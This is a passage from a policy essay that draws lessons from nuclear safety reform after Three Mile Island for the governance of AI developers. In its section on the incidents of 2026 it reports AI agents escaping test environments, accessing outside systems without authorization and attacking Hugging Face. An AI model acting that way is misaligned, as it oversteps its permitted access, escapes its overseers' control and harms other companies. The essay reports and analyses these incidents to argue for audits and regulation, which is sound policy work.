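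Secrecy is the main objection to the arrangement. People living near Peach Bottom could not learn that the industry's own experts thought the plant was badly run. On the other hand, plant staff may speak more freely to reviewers who will not publish what they hear. A group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued for reports that the Institute had given the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency keep them confidential.

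### Which reforms made plants safer

Reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. Plants produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Operators have fewer emergencies to handle at a plant that seldom breaks down, although output is not a direct measure of safety.

The timing suggests that the first new rules were not enough. Output hardly rose in the early 1980s, when plants were closing for modifications, and most of the improvement came later, after training and maintenance had changed. Competition between electricity producers also gave owners a reason to run their plants better in the 1990s. No simple comparison can separate the Institute's influence from the NRC's, because both covered every plant from the start.

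Some of the rules may have made plants less safe for a time. In a 1981 survey, operators complained that constant new orders and reports were distracting them from running their reactors. The industry had an interest in making that complaint, but the NRC's senior managers also worried that year that plants were making so many changes at once that the work could cause problems. In October 1981 the agency set up a committee to review every new general requirement before it was issued, and in 1985 it wrote limits on the changes it could require at existing plants into its regulations.

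A program begun before the accident suggests how the NRC could have set priorities sooner. Its engineers compared some of the oldest reactors with current standards in 137 technical areas and found 27 in which most of the plants fell short in some way. They then judged how much each difference mattered instead of ordering owners to correct everything. In 1980 Congress told the NRC to plan a much broader comparison covering all operating reactors, but later decided it would be inefficient and stopped funding it.

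The best-supported reforms corrected a known cause of the accident. Operators had misread the plant, so better training and instruments were an obvious remedy. Nobody had passed on the warning from Davis-Besse, so the NRC and the Institute both began circulating reports of problems. Those reports could not help when nobody had recognized a problem, as with the corrosion found at Davis-Besse in 2002.

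### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers accessed outside computer systems without authorization during tests or training. The best-known example is the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Random Lengths News, California's government refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems. That count is rough and comes from a governor who wants new legislation, but developers have disclosed several cases themselves.

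The companies responded first. OpenAI paused some training and held back a model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. Outside researchers published reports on the Hugging Face attack, a Senate inquiry began, and legislators proposed new bills. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, sent the Senate a letter. They asked for compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, and accused AI companies of not being fully open about models that had escaped control.

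Nobody has had quite the same role as Kemeny. The nearest equivalent is the California panel, whose four members, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, specialize in technology and public policy. But Governor Newsom asked them to recommend changes to state law rather than investigate what had gone wrong at each company. The outside researchers did investigate an incident, but they depended on the developer for access.

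A national commission with the power to compel testimony could compare incidents at different companies, as Kemeny's staff compared Three Mile Island with Davis-Besse. It could find out whether one developer's AI agents had escaped through a weakness that another developer had already discovered, and whether managers had ignored employees' warnings. Companies have little reason to publish such evidence, and an evaluator working inside one company would rarely see it.

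### An Institute for AI developers

Frontier developers already have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Members use it to share information about risks and safety practices, but it does not inspect and rate its members as the Institute does with nuclear plants.

AI shares some of the conditions that helped the Institute. There are few frontier developers, and a catastrophe caused by one would probably bring restrictions on all. Their engineers would also understand a rival's safeguards better than most government inspectors would.

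Competition is the biggest obstacle. An AI company can win customers when a rival has to withdraw a model. Inspectors borrowed from a competitor might learn valuable research secrets, and companies that agreed to delay their models could face an antitrust case. Permanent inspectors who worked for no developer could reduce the risk to secrets, and Congress could write a narrow antitrust exemption for safety work.

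An AI institute would also need a way to make a bad rating expensive. The nuclear insurer had influence partly because the NRC required utilities to insure their plants. A similar rule for AI would have to cover harm to other people, since a dangerous model may not damage its developer's property. Insurers would struggle to price that risk, but they could refuse to cover a company that would not admit inspectors.

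The oil industry's experience is discouraging. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety body modeled partly on the Institute. Oil companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside their main trade association, although the commission had wanted it kept separate from lobbying. AI companies might make the same choice, especially if no regulator was ready to act when the industry's own inspectors failed.

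### Reform after a near miss

Three Mile Island was a near miss for public health but a disaster for its owner, and it frightened the country. The Davis-Besse incident 18 months earlier was a near miss in every sense, and it changed almost nothing. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry falls between the two. It did not harm the public, and the NRC did not issue detailed fire protection rules until 1980, after Three Mile Island.

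Pathogen laboratories are a more hopeful example. The Army's shipments of live anthrax caused no known illness, yet regulators tightened the select-agent program's rules within two years of the shipments' discovery. They could do so because they already had authority over the laboratories and knew their locations.

The NRC had the same advantage in 1979, when it could withhold licenses and order new equipment without waiting for a new law. No federal agency has comparable powers over AI developers, so the incidents of 2026 led first to promises and voluntary pauses, which the companies could end when they chose. Congress would have to create a regulator before the government could require the industry to make changes after an incident.

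A law written quickly may be too narrow. Before 1979 the NRC prepared so thoroughly for large pipe breaks that it neglected small leaks. Congress could repeat that mistake if it wrote an AI law only about agents that escape during tests and overlooked stolen weights or customers seeking help with a biological weapon.
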